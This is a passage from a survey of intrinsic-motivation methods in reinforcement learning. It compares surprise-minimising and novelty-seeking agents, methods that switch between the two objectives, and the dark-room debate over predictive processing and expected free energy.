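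Rhinehart and colleagues object that no real agent satisfies the first assumption, because it cannot perceive things beyond the range of its sensors. Many different positions of the goat produce the same picture of an empty field. For discrete states, the exact relation is

H(hidden) = H(observed) + H(hidden | observed) − H(observed | hidden)

The second term on the right is the uncertainty about the world that remains after the observation, and the third is sensor noise. Both are zero if the sensor is noiseless and one-to-one. Looking away reduces the first term and increases the second. If a particle is equally likely to be in any of ten cells and the agent sees only a blank wall, the observation has zero entropy and the particle's position has an entropy of 2.3 nats.

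Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, studied the same gap for agents that seek variety. They proved that the hidden entropy is at least the observed entropy minus the sensor noise. This lower limit is useful to a designer who wants high entropy, but a designer who wants low entropy needs an upper limit. The paper also gives one, calculated from the largest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities. As printed, it fails for the paper's extreme example, in which every state looks the same. With four equally likely states, the formula limits the gap to 0.69 nats, but the true gap is 1.39 nats.

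Friston's *Embodied inference and spatial cognition* suggests a partial answer to the objection. It replaces the one-to-one mapping with a weaker condition, that keeping sensory input stable is enough if the input leaves little uncertainty about hidden states. This is correct, because the second term is then small. But the size of that term depends on where the agent points its sensors, and an agent in a dark room makes it large.

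A better defence is that the hidden states in Friston and Ao's argument are mainly those of the agent's body and immediate surroundings. An animal can avoid seeing a goat by turning away, but it can't escape its own temperature that way. The objection is therefore much stronger for distant objects than for the bodily conditions that the free-energy principle was meant to explain.

The later paper *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* instead places the mapping between the average internal state and the average external state for each sensory state, so the senses no longer have to reveal everything outside. However, this mapping supports only the claim that internal states can encode a best guess about the world, and that guess can stay the same while the world changes.

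### A test that recent agents could run

To settle whether surprise should cover observations or beliefs, an experiment would have to compare two agents that have the same world model and exploration policy and differ only in what their reward covers. It would also have to vary how well the model tracks unseen objects and how much effort control takes. The lamp calculation suggests also testing an agent in a quiet room next to something that it knows about but can't predict. With a good enough model, niche creation should draw the agent out of the room, while IC2 should not.

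Researchers now have better models for this than Rhinehart and colleagues had. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that modern recurrent models maintain a belief about the current latent state, which helps most when the agent sees only part of its environment. An experiment would also need to check that the agent's beliefs are accurate, because an agent can be certain and wrong. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tracks both the entropy of an agent's beliefs and their accuracy against the true hidden state, but only as diagnostics, not as a reward.

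Recent agents that turn beliefs into rewards mostly use them for curiosity. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) adds to the task reward a bonus for the divergence of the belief from the model's prediction. This bonus resembles the information-gain reward that led Rhinehart and colleagues' agents to watch monsters. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) rewards an agent for reducing its uncertainty about hidden parameters and the location of relics. The weight on this reward shrinks from match to match, so that the agent explores in early matches and uses what it has learned in later ones. Neither bonus rewards the agent for keeping the world stable. Furutanpey and Dustdar's penalty for unpredictable outcomes comes closer to doing so, but their method assumes that the agent sees the full state.

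The largest recent comparison also leaves the question open. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards on agents built around DreamerV3's world model. Nine reward curiosity, four reward visits to rare states, eleven reward the agent's ability to produce distinguishable outcomes, and none rewards low surprise. Curiosity gave the best overall results, but the study judged each reward by how well the resulting world model supported later tasks, such as walking or crafting tools. An agent that had tagged every particle in its first few minutes might do badly on that measure, because it would have left itself little to learn from.

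## When an agent should seek surprise and when it should avoid it

A surprise-minimising agent has little left to learn once it has stopped everything around it, while a novelty-seeking agent has no reason to stop anything. Hugessen and colleagues built two small worlds that show these problems. Maze is a static grid with a goal. An agent rewarded for low surprise stands still there because nothing changes unless it moves, while an agent rewarded for high surprise explores the corridors and reaches the goal. In Butterflies, the world described earlier, the surprise minimiser learned to catch butterflies and the maximiser did not.

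A designer who knew the environment could choose whether to reward or penalise surprise. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers often don't know the environment, and that the same agent may need to seek surprise in some situations and avoid it in others. For example, a household robot may do much the same chores every day but then have to put out a fire.

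Part of the difficulty is that surprise mixes what an agent could learn with what it can't. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an exact Bayesian predictor

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible entropy

where the information gain concerns the rules of the environment. Four simple cases, in nats, show why this matters:

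| What the agent is about to observe | Expected surprise | Information gain | Irreducible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp it knows to be always off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A lamp it knows to flicker at even odds | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| An untried switch that either always works or never does, at even odds | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar wood, with every probability of catching fire equally likely | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

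The flicker, the switch and the wood have the same expected surprise, so a reward based on surprise alone can't distinguish them, whether it favours or penalises surprise. A novelty-seeker is drawn to the flicker as strongly as to the switch, and a surprise minimiser avoids both equally.

### Two policies in one body

In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues gave one agent two policies that take turns. The Explore policy acts for a fixed number of steps, then the Control policy takes over. Control earns SMiRL's reward for each observation, and Explore earns the negative of whatever Control earns in the turn that follows. Explore therefore does best by leaving the agent where Control can't easily make things familiar, and Control does best by learning to recover from such places. In practice, the researchers counted only the second half of Control's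 turn, so that Control could pass through surprising states to reach unsurprising ones.

This arrangement is meant to prevent the noisy-television problem. If no two hidden states can produce the same observation, the earlier relation between observed and hidden entropy reduces to

entropy of observations = entropy of states + average noise within a state

An agent that maximises only the left-hand side will, if it can move freely, divide its time among rooms in proportion to eʰ, where h is the noise in each room. With three dark rooms and one room whose flashing lights carry 5 nats of noise, it would spend 98% of its time with the lights. In the two-policy game, Control has time to take the agent to a dark room before the surprise counts, so the noise adds nothing and Explore can raise the entropy only by varying which dark room the agent ends up in.

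Fickinger and colleagues prove that under these conditions the agent will come within one turn's travel of every state. The proof assumes that the agent can reliably get from any state to a dark room and back within a turn, so the method depends on the same kind of quiet spot that traps a SMiRL agent.

The test environment was a grid of four rooms, some empty and others containing lights that changed colour at random. The agent saw only the 5 by 5 squares around it. It could flip switches to stop the lights, and lock doors with a key. During training, the two-policy agent visited all four rooms. SMiRL agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall, and the random lights distracted RND agents, which never learned to use the switches. The contest between the two policies, Explore and Control, also produced a sequence of skills. Control learned to go to a dark room, Explore learned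 to go back to the lights, and Control then learned to lock the door between the dark room and the lights.

The researchers also trained agents on four Atari games without showing them the score. The two-policy agent scored higher than SMiRL, RND and two other methods in three of the four. However, the researchers let the two policies take turns of different lengths and tuned those lengths to the environment, so the balance between exploration and control was still partly their choice.

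### Half an episode each

Mixture of Surprises (MOSS), by Zhao and colleagues, also alternates between seeking and avoiding surprise, but without the contest. It trains a single network that receives a list of random numbers, called a skill, as an extra input. In the first half of every episode, the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is higher for more surprising transitions. In the second half, they lie between −1 and 0, and the reward changes sign, so less surprising transitions score higher. The network can then learn separate behaviours for the two objectives. When Zhao and colleagues used the same range for both halves, performance fell sharply.

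Surprise here depends on how far a transition lies from the most similar transitions in a sample of the agent's experience. The reward is plus or minus ln(1 + average distance), where each distance is between codes that a network learns.

In the main test, agents practised for two million steps without a task, then had 100,000 steps to learn one of twelve tasks with a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged robot or robot arm. Over twelve seeds, MOSS's overall score was 6% higher than CIC's, which is the same method with only the surprise-seeking half. The gain was large for the four-legged robot, where MOSS scored 635 at walking and CIC scored 460, but there was no gain on the walker's running task, where MOSS scored 531 and CIC scored 535. In the Doom games, MOSS scored 510 on DefendTheLine and about 63,500 on TakeCover, compared with 462 and about 51,800 for a version that only minimised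 surprise.

These results show that practising both objectives prepares an agent well for later tasks, but not that the agent can tell which objective a situation calls for, since it spends half its time on each regardless. Nothing in the robot tasks moves on its own, so the surprise-minimising half can't have helped by teaching the agents to control outside disturbances. It may have taught them to hold a steady pose, which would fit the rise in the four-legged robot's standing score from 717 to 911. Zhao and colleagues list the fixed schedule as a limitation, and report that a more complex switching rule performed better but needed tuning and extra computation.

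### A bandit that picks the direction

S-Adapt, a method from Hugessen and colleagues, lets the agent choose at the start of each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise throughout it. The method treats this choice as a bandit problem, in which an agent has to learn by trial which of several options works best. The agent takes each option's average feedback so far, adds a bonus if it has seldom tried that option, and picks the option with the higher total.

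The feedback can't be task reward, because there isn't any, and it can't be surprise itself, because the two options pull surprise in opposite directions. Hugessen and colleagues instead measure how far the agent has moved entropy away from what random behaviour produces:

f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / |H(random)|

H(agent) is the entropy of the density fitted to the episode, and H(random) is the average entropy for an agent that acted at random before training began. The reasoning is that a random agent can't respond to what it sees, so a large departure from its entropy in either direction is a sign of control. The relative entropy gap is based on the same comparison, but S-Adapt uses the gap during training.

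With five seeds and ten million steps of training, S-Adapt settled on maximising surprise in Maze and reliably reached the goal. In Tetris it settled on minimising surprise and stopped losing. It also performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the task reward in simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout.

The results with butterflies were less encouraging, because S-Adapt chose opposite goals on different maps. On a large map of 32 by 32 squares, it minimised surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On a small map of 10 by 10 squares, it maximised surprise and avoided them. This happened because the feedback depends on the entropy a random agent reaches. Suppose that catching butterflies brings entropy down to 6 and avoiding them raises it to 11. If butterflies are sparse, a random agent rarely meets one, and its entropy might be 10. Catching then earns feedback of 0.4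 and avoiding only 0.1. If the map is crowded, a random agent catches many butterflies by accident, and its entropy might be 7. Catching then earns 0.14 and avoiding 0.57, so the bandit chooses to maximise surprise.

Hugessen and colleagues confirmed this by varying the density of butterflies on the large map. The agent avoided butterflies at high densities, caught nearly all of them at very low density, and kept switching in between. S-Adapt therefore chooses whichever goal, seeking or avoiding surprise, lets a trained agent differ most from an untrained one. This difference is a reasonable measure of skill, but using it leads the agent to avoid butterflies where they are easiest to catch.

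The formula also suits some kinds of observation better than others. Entropies of yes-or-no squares are never negative, but the entropy of a bell curve can be close to zero, and then a small change produces very large feedback. With the TakeCover entropies given earlier, −5.9 for random play and −13.2 for SMiRL, the feedback would be 1.2. A change of units that raised both entropies by 6 would increase the feedback to 73. The same option would still be better, but the bonus for trying the other one would be negligible by comparison.

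Hugessen and colleagues used bell curves for the original Atari version of Freeway, in which a player scores by getting a chicken across a busy road. From the screen image alone, the surprise minimiser scored zero. S-Adapt scored slightly more than the surprise maximiser, and the agent with the task reward scored most. This conflicts with Fickinger and colleagues' experiments, in which Freeway was the game that suited SMiRL best. The two groups used different learning algorithms and set up their densities differently, so the game alone doesn't explain either result.

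### One reward that separates learnable surprise from noise

All three methods keep two opposite rewards and alternate between them. Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that this is unnecessary, and that it makes learning harder because the reward keeps changing. (The objection is weaker for S-Adapt, whose policy receives the current direction as an input and keeps it for the whole episode.) Their method, PRIME, which they published in July 2026, uses a single reward that treats the learnable and the irreducible parts of surprise differently. Its target for taking action a in state s is

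U(s, a) = information gain − λ × irreducible entropy

where λ sets how heavily the agent avoids noise that it can't learn to predict. Because expected surprise is the sum of the two parts, the target also equals

U(s, a) = expected surprise − (1 + λ) × irreducible entropy

With λ at 0.5, the value used in their experiments, the untried switch scores 0.69, the steady lamp 0 and the known flicker −0.35. An agent that follows this target explores wherever it has something to learn. Once it has learned the rules, only the penalty remains, so it prefers predictable outcomes. Both behaviours come from one formula, the preference-free version of expected free energy mentioned earlier.

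The unfamiliar wood scores −0.06, slightly worse than the lamp that is always off. For a single observation, the noise in the wood outweighs what the agent would learn. PRIME partly guards against this by reducing the penalty when the next few steps are likely to lead somewhere informative.

Calculating information gain is much harder in a real program than in these examples. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of a pretrained sequence model's prediction probabilities can match information gain in every environment. Furutanpey and Dustdar first planned to use the disagreement among five networks, but the networks soon agreed almost perfectly, so in practice PRIME relies on the action counts mentioned earlier.

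The experiment tested PRIME and several other methods on Maze and Butterflies, with fifteen seeds each and the same settings in both worlds. Both maps were 10 by 10 squares, each episode lasted 100 steps, and Butterflies started with six butterflies. The maze figure is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal during its best run of twenty.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in Maze |
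|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement (a curiosity method) | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

SMiRL fails in the maze, as expected. Its result on Butterflies is also poor, since an agent that walks to the middle of the map and stays there catches 2.45. SMiRL may have needed more training, as these agents trained for 250,000 steps, a fortieth of the number Hugessen and colleagues used.

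PRIME, the only new method in the table, does reasonably well in both worlds, but so does RND, a novelty-seeking method from 2018. With all fifteen seeds, RND reached the maze's goal in every episode of its best run, and it caught only 0.21 fewer butterflies than PRIME. If plain novelty-seeking can manage both tasks, they are a weak test of whether an agent needs to switch between seeking and avoiding surprise. Furutanpey and Dustdar chose PRIME's settings with both tasks in mind and ran the other methods with published settings, so the comparison doesn't favour RND.

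The noise in Butterflies also runs out. Each butterfly the agent catches is gone for good, so an agent attracted to random movement finds less and less of it. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that this world doesn't test whether PRIME avoids noise, and that a proper test needs a persistent source of noise.

PRIME also catches butterflies for different reasons than SMiRL does. It counts how often the agent has taken each action at each position with a given number of butterflies left. Catching a butterfly changes that number, so every square on the map becomes a situation the agent has rarely or never counted, and the agent can earn a new round of novelty rewards. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe PRIME as a novelty-seeker in this world. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that PRIME's penalty on noise can make an agent impose order.

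Late in training, every agent without a task reward stopped reaching the maze's goal. PRIME's success rate over its last twenty episodes was 0.04, while the agent trained on the task reward kept succeeding with fourteen of fifteen seeds. The theory behind PRIME predicts this, because an agent that has learned the maze gains nothing from walking through it again. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest saving the agent at its peak and then training it on a task. That would work if the agent were only preparing for a task, but a robot looking after a house would need a reason to keep doing useful things after learning how. SMiRL's reward does last, because an agent that lets disorder return loses reward however well it understands the disorder.

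Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, found another drawback of pursuing information alone. Their simulated agents explored a grid with patches of slippery ice and lava. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most squares, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn its random effects and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment, or influence over what happens next, stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards gave the most discoveries per death. The advantage was smaller when the agent had to learn its own representation of the grid from images.

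### The alarm and the noisy display

Experiments like these can't separate a poor reward from a poor learning algorithm. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (October 2026) avoid the problem by working out mathematically what a perfect optimiser of each reward would do. They judge a policy by the records it leaves. One policy explores at least as well as another if someone with the first policy's records could imitate the second's as accurately as they liked, whichever possible world the agent was in.

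The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes, and it can hear the alarm in both. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display blank. Play never reveals the answer, but keeps the display active with a digit that the agent controls and a colour that it knows to be random. Inspection is strictly better exploration, because somebody with the inspection records can imitate the play records by making up random colours. The reverse is impossible because silence so far is compatible with both a late alarm and no alarm.

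A perfect optimiser chooses play when rewarded for surprising observations or for empowerment, and also when given a bonus for rarely seen observations if it has at least 64 steps. When rewarded for information gain, it chooses inspection if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If they count equally and the agent can wait forever, the modes tie, because listening for the alarm eventually brings the same total of 1.39 nats. Viteri and colleagues also prove more generally that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, total information gain always ranks a strictly better explorer higher.

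Furutanpey and Dustdar do not analyse surprise minimisation, but the machine is simple enough to work out what a surprise minimiser would do. Both modes start with 1.39 nats of expected surprise. After that, inspection adds none because the display is blank, while play adds 0.69 nats per reading because the display keeps running. A surprise minimiser therefore chooses inspection and gets all the evidence available. If inspection left the display running and play switched it off, the minimiser would choose play and never learn the answer. In that case, a perfect optimiser of PRIME's target would also choose play with the penalty weight (0.5) and discount (0.9) that Furutanpey and Dustdar used, because the continuing penalty for random colours would exceed the value of the answer. Subtracting noise from the reward keeps an agent from pursuing useless noise, but it can also keep the agent away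 from a noisy place where it would learn something important.

### Language models rewarded for confidence

In 2025 and 2026, a related idea spread among researchers who train language models. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded models for low entropy in their own predictions of the next word or word fragment, without checking any answers. One model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 11% to 27%, while a reward for correct formatting alone raised it to 16%. They trained the model on the same thirty problems they tested it on, though without the answers. The gains may not last. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that after a few updates with an entropy reward, a model produced the same character whatever the prompt. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in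 *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, although training on small sets of problems could avoid it. They also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time. For 22 of them, its answer stayed right or wrong as before, and the model only became more certain of it. This kind of training lowers surprise at the model's own outputs rather than at states of the world, and the model can always make those outputs more predictable by repeating itself.

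### A test that would separate the proposals

Furutanpey and Dustdar left two experiments for later: a direct comparison with S-Adapt and MOSS, and a test in a world with persistent noise. A single experiment could cover both, using a map with a screen of static that the agent can't switch off, a quiet maze that it has never seen, and butterflies that keep arriving through a gate several steps away. Shutting the gate would stop them only for a while, so the agent would have to keep going back. The experimenters would vary the number of butterflies from few to many, and run SMiRL, RND, the three switching methods and PRIME with the same observations and amount of training. PRIME's counts would have to leave out the number of butterflies, so that catching one earned no novelty bonus. Training would continue long after the agents had learned the maze, and the experimenters would score behaviour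 at the end instead of at its peak.

The proposals predict different results. RND should spend much of its time at the screen, and SMiRL should shut the gate but ignore the maze. S-Adapt should switch between seeking and avoiding surprise as the map becomes more crowded, even though shutting the gate remains equally useful. PRIME should explore the maze, ignore the screen, and keep shutting the gate after it has nothing left to learn. If PRIME did all of this with one setting at every level of crowding, there would be little reason to switch between two rewards. If it stopped shutting the gate at that point, an agent would still need a separate reward for keeping its surroundings stable and a way to decide when to apply it.

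## The dark-room problem: where do preferences come from?

An agent that aims only to keep its surroundings quiet has no reason to leave a quiet place. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces this idea to the mathematician David Mumford, who remarked in 1992 that a brain striving for perfect prediction is striving for something like Nirvana. Mumford's observation later became an objection. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses it through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The puzzle is why animals don't look for a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

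Sun and Firestone (2020) made the case more forcefully in *The Dark Room Problem*. They criticised predictive processing, a family of theories, including Friston's, in which the mind's core aim is to minimise its prediction errors. A person in a dark, soundproof room with a comfortable chair would make almost no such errors, yet most people would be bored within hours and desperate within weeks. Following Klein, Sun and Firestone argued that these theories cannot use hunger to explain why a person would leave, because hunger in such a room is easy to predict, rising steadily until the person dies. If only prediction errors can move an agent, correctly predicted hunger gives it no reason to get up.

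Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, separates three complaints that are all called the dark-room problem. The first is that the theory predicts the wrong behaviour, since animals don't try to rid themselves of stimulation. The second is that it can't explain exploration and play, even if something gets the animal out of the room. The third is that the theory becomes trivial, because its defenders can credit the animal with whatever expectations fit, which leaves nothing to test. Answering one complaint can make another worse, and Sims notes that the charge of triviality arises because defenders explain rich behaviour by expectations that evolution has supposedly built in.

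### Creatures that expect light

Friston replies that a dark room is surprising to creatures like us because we don't expect to be in one. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) formalise this reply. The objection assumes that agents minimise H[S], the entropy of their states, which is lowest where nothing changes. According to the theory, they minimise H[S|m], their average surprise under a model m that already contains expectations, such as having enough water and blood sugar. The model differs between species. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a human doesn't expect long periods in the dark, although a bat might.

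Average surprise is entropy plus the model's error, and the reply to the dark-room problem depends on that error. Suppose a person's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01. In a room that is always dark, the entropy is zero, but every moment carries 4.6 nats of surprise, all of it model error. Outside, where light and dark occur in the expected proportions, the average is 0.06 nats. The person should leave to minimise surprise, which answers the objection that this goal produces the wrong behaviour.

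But model error is also the part of surprise that learning can remove. Someone who stayed in the room and came to expect darkness would reach zero surprise, which is lower than 0.06. The reply therefore needs an expectation of light that persists despite the evidence, and a reason why people have that expectation and not another.

The need to survive explains why an agent would leave the dark room in some cases. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone test how far this explanation goes by imagining a room with a nutrient drip and a thermostat. This "Homeostatic Room" meets every bodily expectation, but people would probably still leave. A defender of surprise minimisation can reply that people also expect to see friends and go hiking, but then the defender has to add an expectation for every new thing that people do.

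Sun and Firestone compare this with behaviourism, B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. The explanation "We dance because we predict that we won't stay still" has the same fault. The comparison is less fair to expectations about temperature or blood sugar, because a physiologist can measure the range an animal maintains and use it to predict what the animal will do in a new situation. Friston's reply can therefore give a non-trivial explanation of why a hungry person leaves the room, but not of why a well-fed person does.

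### Does planning ahead make an agent curious?

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, answer the problem without needing a list of what people like. An agent that has to keep surprise low for a long time should learn about its world now, even if learning is surprising, because it will predict and act better later. Such an agent minimises expected free energy, whose information terms, they write, "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism". They concede that this may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail.

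Sun and Firestone object that the reply has no stated time horizon. The horizon could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, and unless it is specified, almost any outing can count as a way to gain knowledge for later use. They also mention people who have little to learn or no time to use what they learn, such as someone replaying a favourite song or a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip.

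Three of the four authors of *Curious Inferences* had raised a more technical difficulty in the same year. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked whether the information terms really follow from minimising free energy in the future. The usual argument is that an agent which minimises free energy must believe that it will continue to do so, since otherwise it would choose plans that don't, and it would not be that kind of agent. Millidge and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle what "free energy in the future" means. For a plan π, there are at least two candidates:

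free energy of the future = E[ln q(s | o) − ln p(o, s)]

expected free energy = E[ln q(s | π) − ln p(o, s)]

Here p includes the agent's preferences, and E is an average over what the agent predicts will happen. The formulas differ only in their first term. The free energy of the future uses the beliefs the agent will hold after the observation, as ordinary variational free energy does, and is also an upper bound on expected surprise. Expected free energy uses the beliefs the agent holds beforehand. It equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, so with accurate beliefs it is lower than expected surprise, and seeking information widens the gap.

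A small dark room shows what the subtraction does. An agent sits in the dark and mildly prefers it, with a preference of 0.6 for "dark" and 0.4 for "light". It can stay as it is, try a switch that either always works or never does (at even odds), or watch a screen that is light or dark at random, which its model treats as pure noise. With accurate beliefs, the scores for one step, in nats, are:

| Option | Free energy of the future | Information gain | Expected free energy | Divergence from desired future |
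|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Try the switch | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Watch the screen | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

Lower scores are better. An agent that minimises the free energy of the future stays in the dark, and one that minimises expected free energy tries the switch. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in expected free energy "by construction" and does not come from variational inference. They also say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because one way of splitting it up contains information gain as a penalty. That claim is too strong for this example, because with equal preferences for light and dark, staying and trying the switch would both score 0.69, and the agent would be indifferent to information.

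Curiosity doesn't keep the agent out of the dark for long, either. After one press it knows whether the switch works, so it has no more information to gain and goes back to the dark. If its preference for darkness had been above 0.8, it would not have tried the switch at all. If it had preferred light, the switch would have scored better than staying in the dark under both formulas, but better than the screen only under expected free energy. The formulas therefore give different results for whether to stay or try the switch only when the preference for darkness is between 0.5 and 0.8. Furutanpey and Dustdar's agent PRIME, which has no preferences, similarly stopped visiting the goal of a maze that it had learned.

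The last column of the table shows Millidge and colleagues' alternative, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. It keeps the information term. It also becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives, so an agent could use the same quantity to perceive and plan. However, it subtracts both the information and the noise in the observations, so the random screen scores as well as the switch. Millidge and colleagues describe this as a second exploratory drive, but it would also leave an agent open to the noisy-television problem.

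### Later attempts at a derivation

The dispute was still open in 2024, when *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* observed that the other forms of variational free energy follow from a clear root definition, but that the literature identifies no such definition for expected free energy.

One defence of expected free energy is that the formula works. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) argues that it approximates the policy of an ideal reward-seeking agent, which values information because knowing more can help it get more reward. This is a good reason for an engineer to use the formula, but it depends on reward, not surprise. It also justifies seeking information only when it is useful. An ideal reward-seeker would give up no reward to learn a fact that could not change any of its choices, whereas expected free energy assigns value to every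 nat of information.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) attributes exploration to the part of expected free energy that matches predicted outcomes to preferred ones. An agent with broad preferences then has a reason to keep its future varied. This still depends on the agent's preferences, because an agent that preferred only darkness would have no such reason. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) has planning emerge more directly, "by placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy". It assumes that the agent already believes it will act to minimise expected free energy.

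The most complete derivation so far is from June 2026. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, leave variational free energy unchanged and add three "epistemic priors" to the agent's model:

- a plan is more probable if it could lead to many different states;
- a state is more probable if it produces clear observations;
- an observation is more probable if it would teach the agent about its model's parameters.

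The last of these multiplies an outcome's weight by the exponential of the information it would bring, so an outcome that would bring 0.69 nats has its weight doubled. Minimising ordinary variational free energy on the enlarged model then amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a complexity term that penalises beliefs for departing from the original model.

This answers part of the 2020 criticism, since one procedure can now handle both perception and planning. But Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors to produce the terms they needed, and they call them necessary for information-seeking. This is consistent with Millidge and colleagues' view that free energy alone doesn't produce it. The priors also depend on the agent's current beliefs, so they are not fixed in advance as preferences are. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (October 2026) extends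 the method to agents that are still learning how their world works. It needs four such priors, and a further correction to cancel a reward that variational free energy would otherwise give for random action. Anyone who wants to explain animal curiosity this way still has to say why an animal's model would contain such priors. Natural selection is a possible answer, but Friston gave the same answer for the expectation of light.

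### Expectations firm enough to act on

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, try to explain why a person in a dark room doesn't just learn to expect darkness. They say that an expectation works as a goal when it has high precision. Some bodily expectations have high precision from birth, habits gain it through repetition, and people pick up other firm expectations from parents and peers. The relative precision of these expectations can change. In a hunger striker, for example, a political expectation temporarily has more precision than the expectation of being fed. People also come to expect progress in reducing their prediction errors, which a dark room doesn't offer.

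They answer the charge of triviality by saying that ordinary psychology has the same problem, since it is also circular to say that people give to charity because they want to act charitably. Their account can at least describe how a goal forms and when it lapses, as when a child who sees herself as a maths whiz finds that she isn't and revises that expectation.

Klein's main objection, which he develops in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), is about how predictions are revised. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum set out its steps in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024). Suppose a woman drinks because of the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction has to resist evidence, because otherwise a long thirst would count against it and she would stop expecting to drink. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she has to drop the prediction at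 once. The theory could add an exception for contaminated water, then others for fasts and hunger strikes, but no creature could store a complete list. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, beliefs and desires are separate, so the woman can stop wanting the water without changing her beliefs about thirst.

Precision gives a partial answer because it can vary with the situation, but the theory then has to explain what raises or lowers it. Junker and colleagues warn that if the agent adjusts precision as it sees fit, desire has become an unacknowledged part of the theory.

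Sun and Firestone object similarly to the word "optimistic". Predicting optimistically means predicting what one wants, and an ascetic and a party-goer would count different forecasts as optimistic. In their view the theory is "smuggling in desires". (Klein makes the slightly different argument that predictions can't do what desires do.) Sun and Firestone also give examples of firm predictions that people don't try to fulfil. A man who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash with him, and a voter who is sure that her candidate will lose doesn't campaign for the opponent. These cases are harder for Van de Cruys and colleagues than the dark room, because if confidence turned expectations into goals, the most confident pessimists should work hardest to bring about what they fear.

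In an unpublished note, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) raises the further problem of speed. In the standard theory, only prediction errors travel up through the brain. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the brain needs many guesses to arrive at "elephant". If the signal is detailed enough to identify the elephant, the brain could have sent that description up directly, without first sending a prediction down. An animal facing a lion doesn't have time for many rounds of guessing. This makes a separate, fast signal of danger or need more plausible, though it doesn't rule out prediction errors, which Klein accepts work well in motor control and some kinds of learning.

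Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2020) that desires are real but consist of webs of prior "beliefs". Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld discuss a related proposal in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024), that the brain gives some predictions priority over others. Both proposals have to explain, without appealing to what the person wants, what makes a prediction motivating.

### Are preferences reward under another name?

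Junker and colleagues argue that the two sides have been discussing different theories. In the older one, which includes the mountain car, a single set of predictions both describes the world and drives action, so Klein's objection applies in full. In the newer one, agents plan with expected free energy, and the usual programs store beliefs and preferences separately. Matrices A and B hold the agent's beliefs about observations and about how states change, and matrix C holds its preferred outcomes.

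An agent might prefer to see red but find, after much exploring, that everything around it is blue. It then updates A to expect blue but leaves C unchanged, so it still prefers red. Junker and colleagues consider anything that guides choices and stays the same when beliefs change to be a desire, whatever it is called in the equations.

For these agents, preferences are almost the same as rewards, since exponentiating a reward turns it into a preference distribution. The remaining differences are the information term and the hope that an agent could learn its preferences the way it learns facts.

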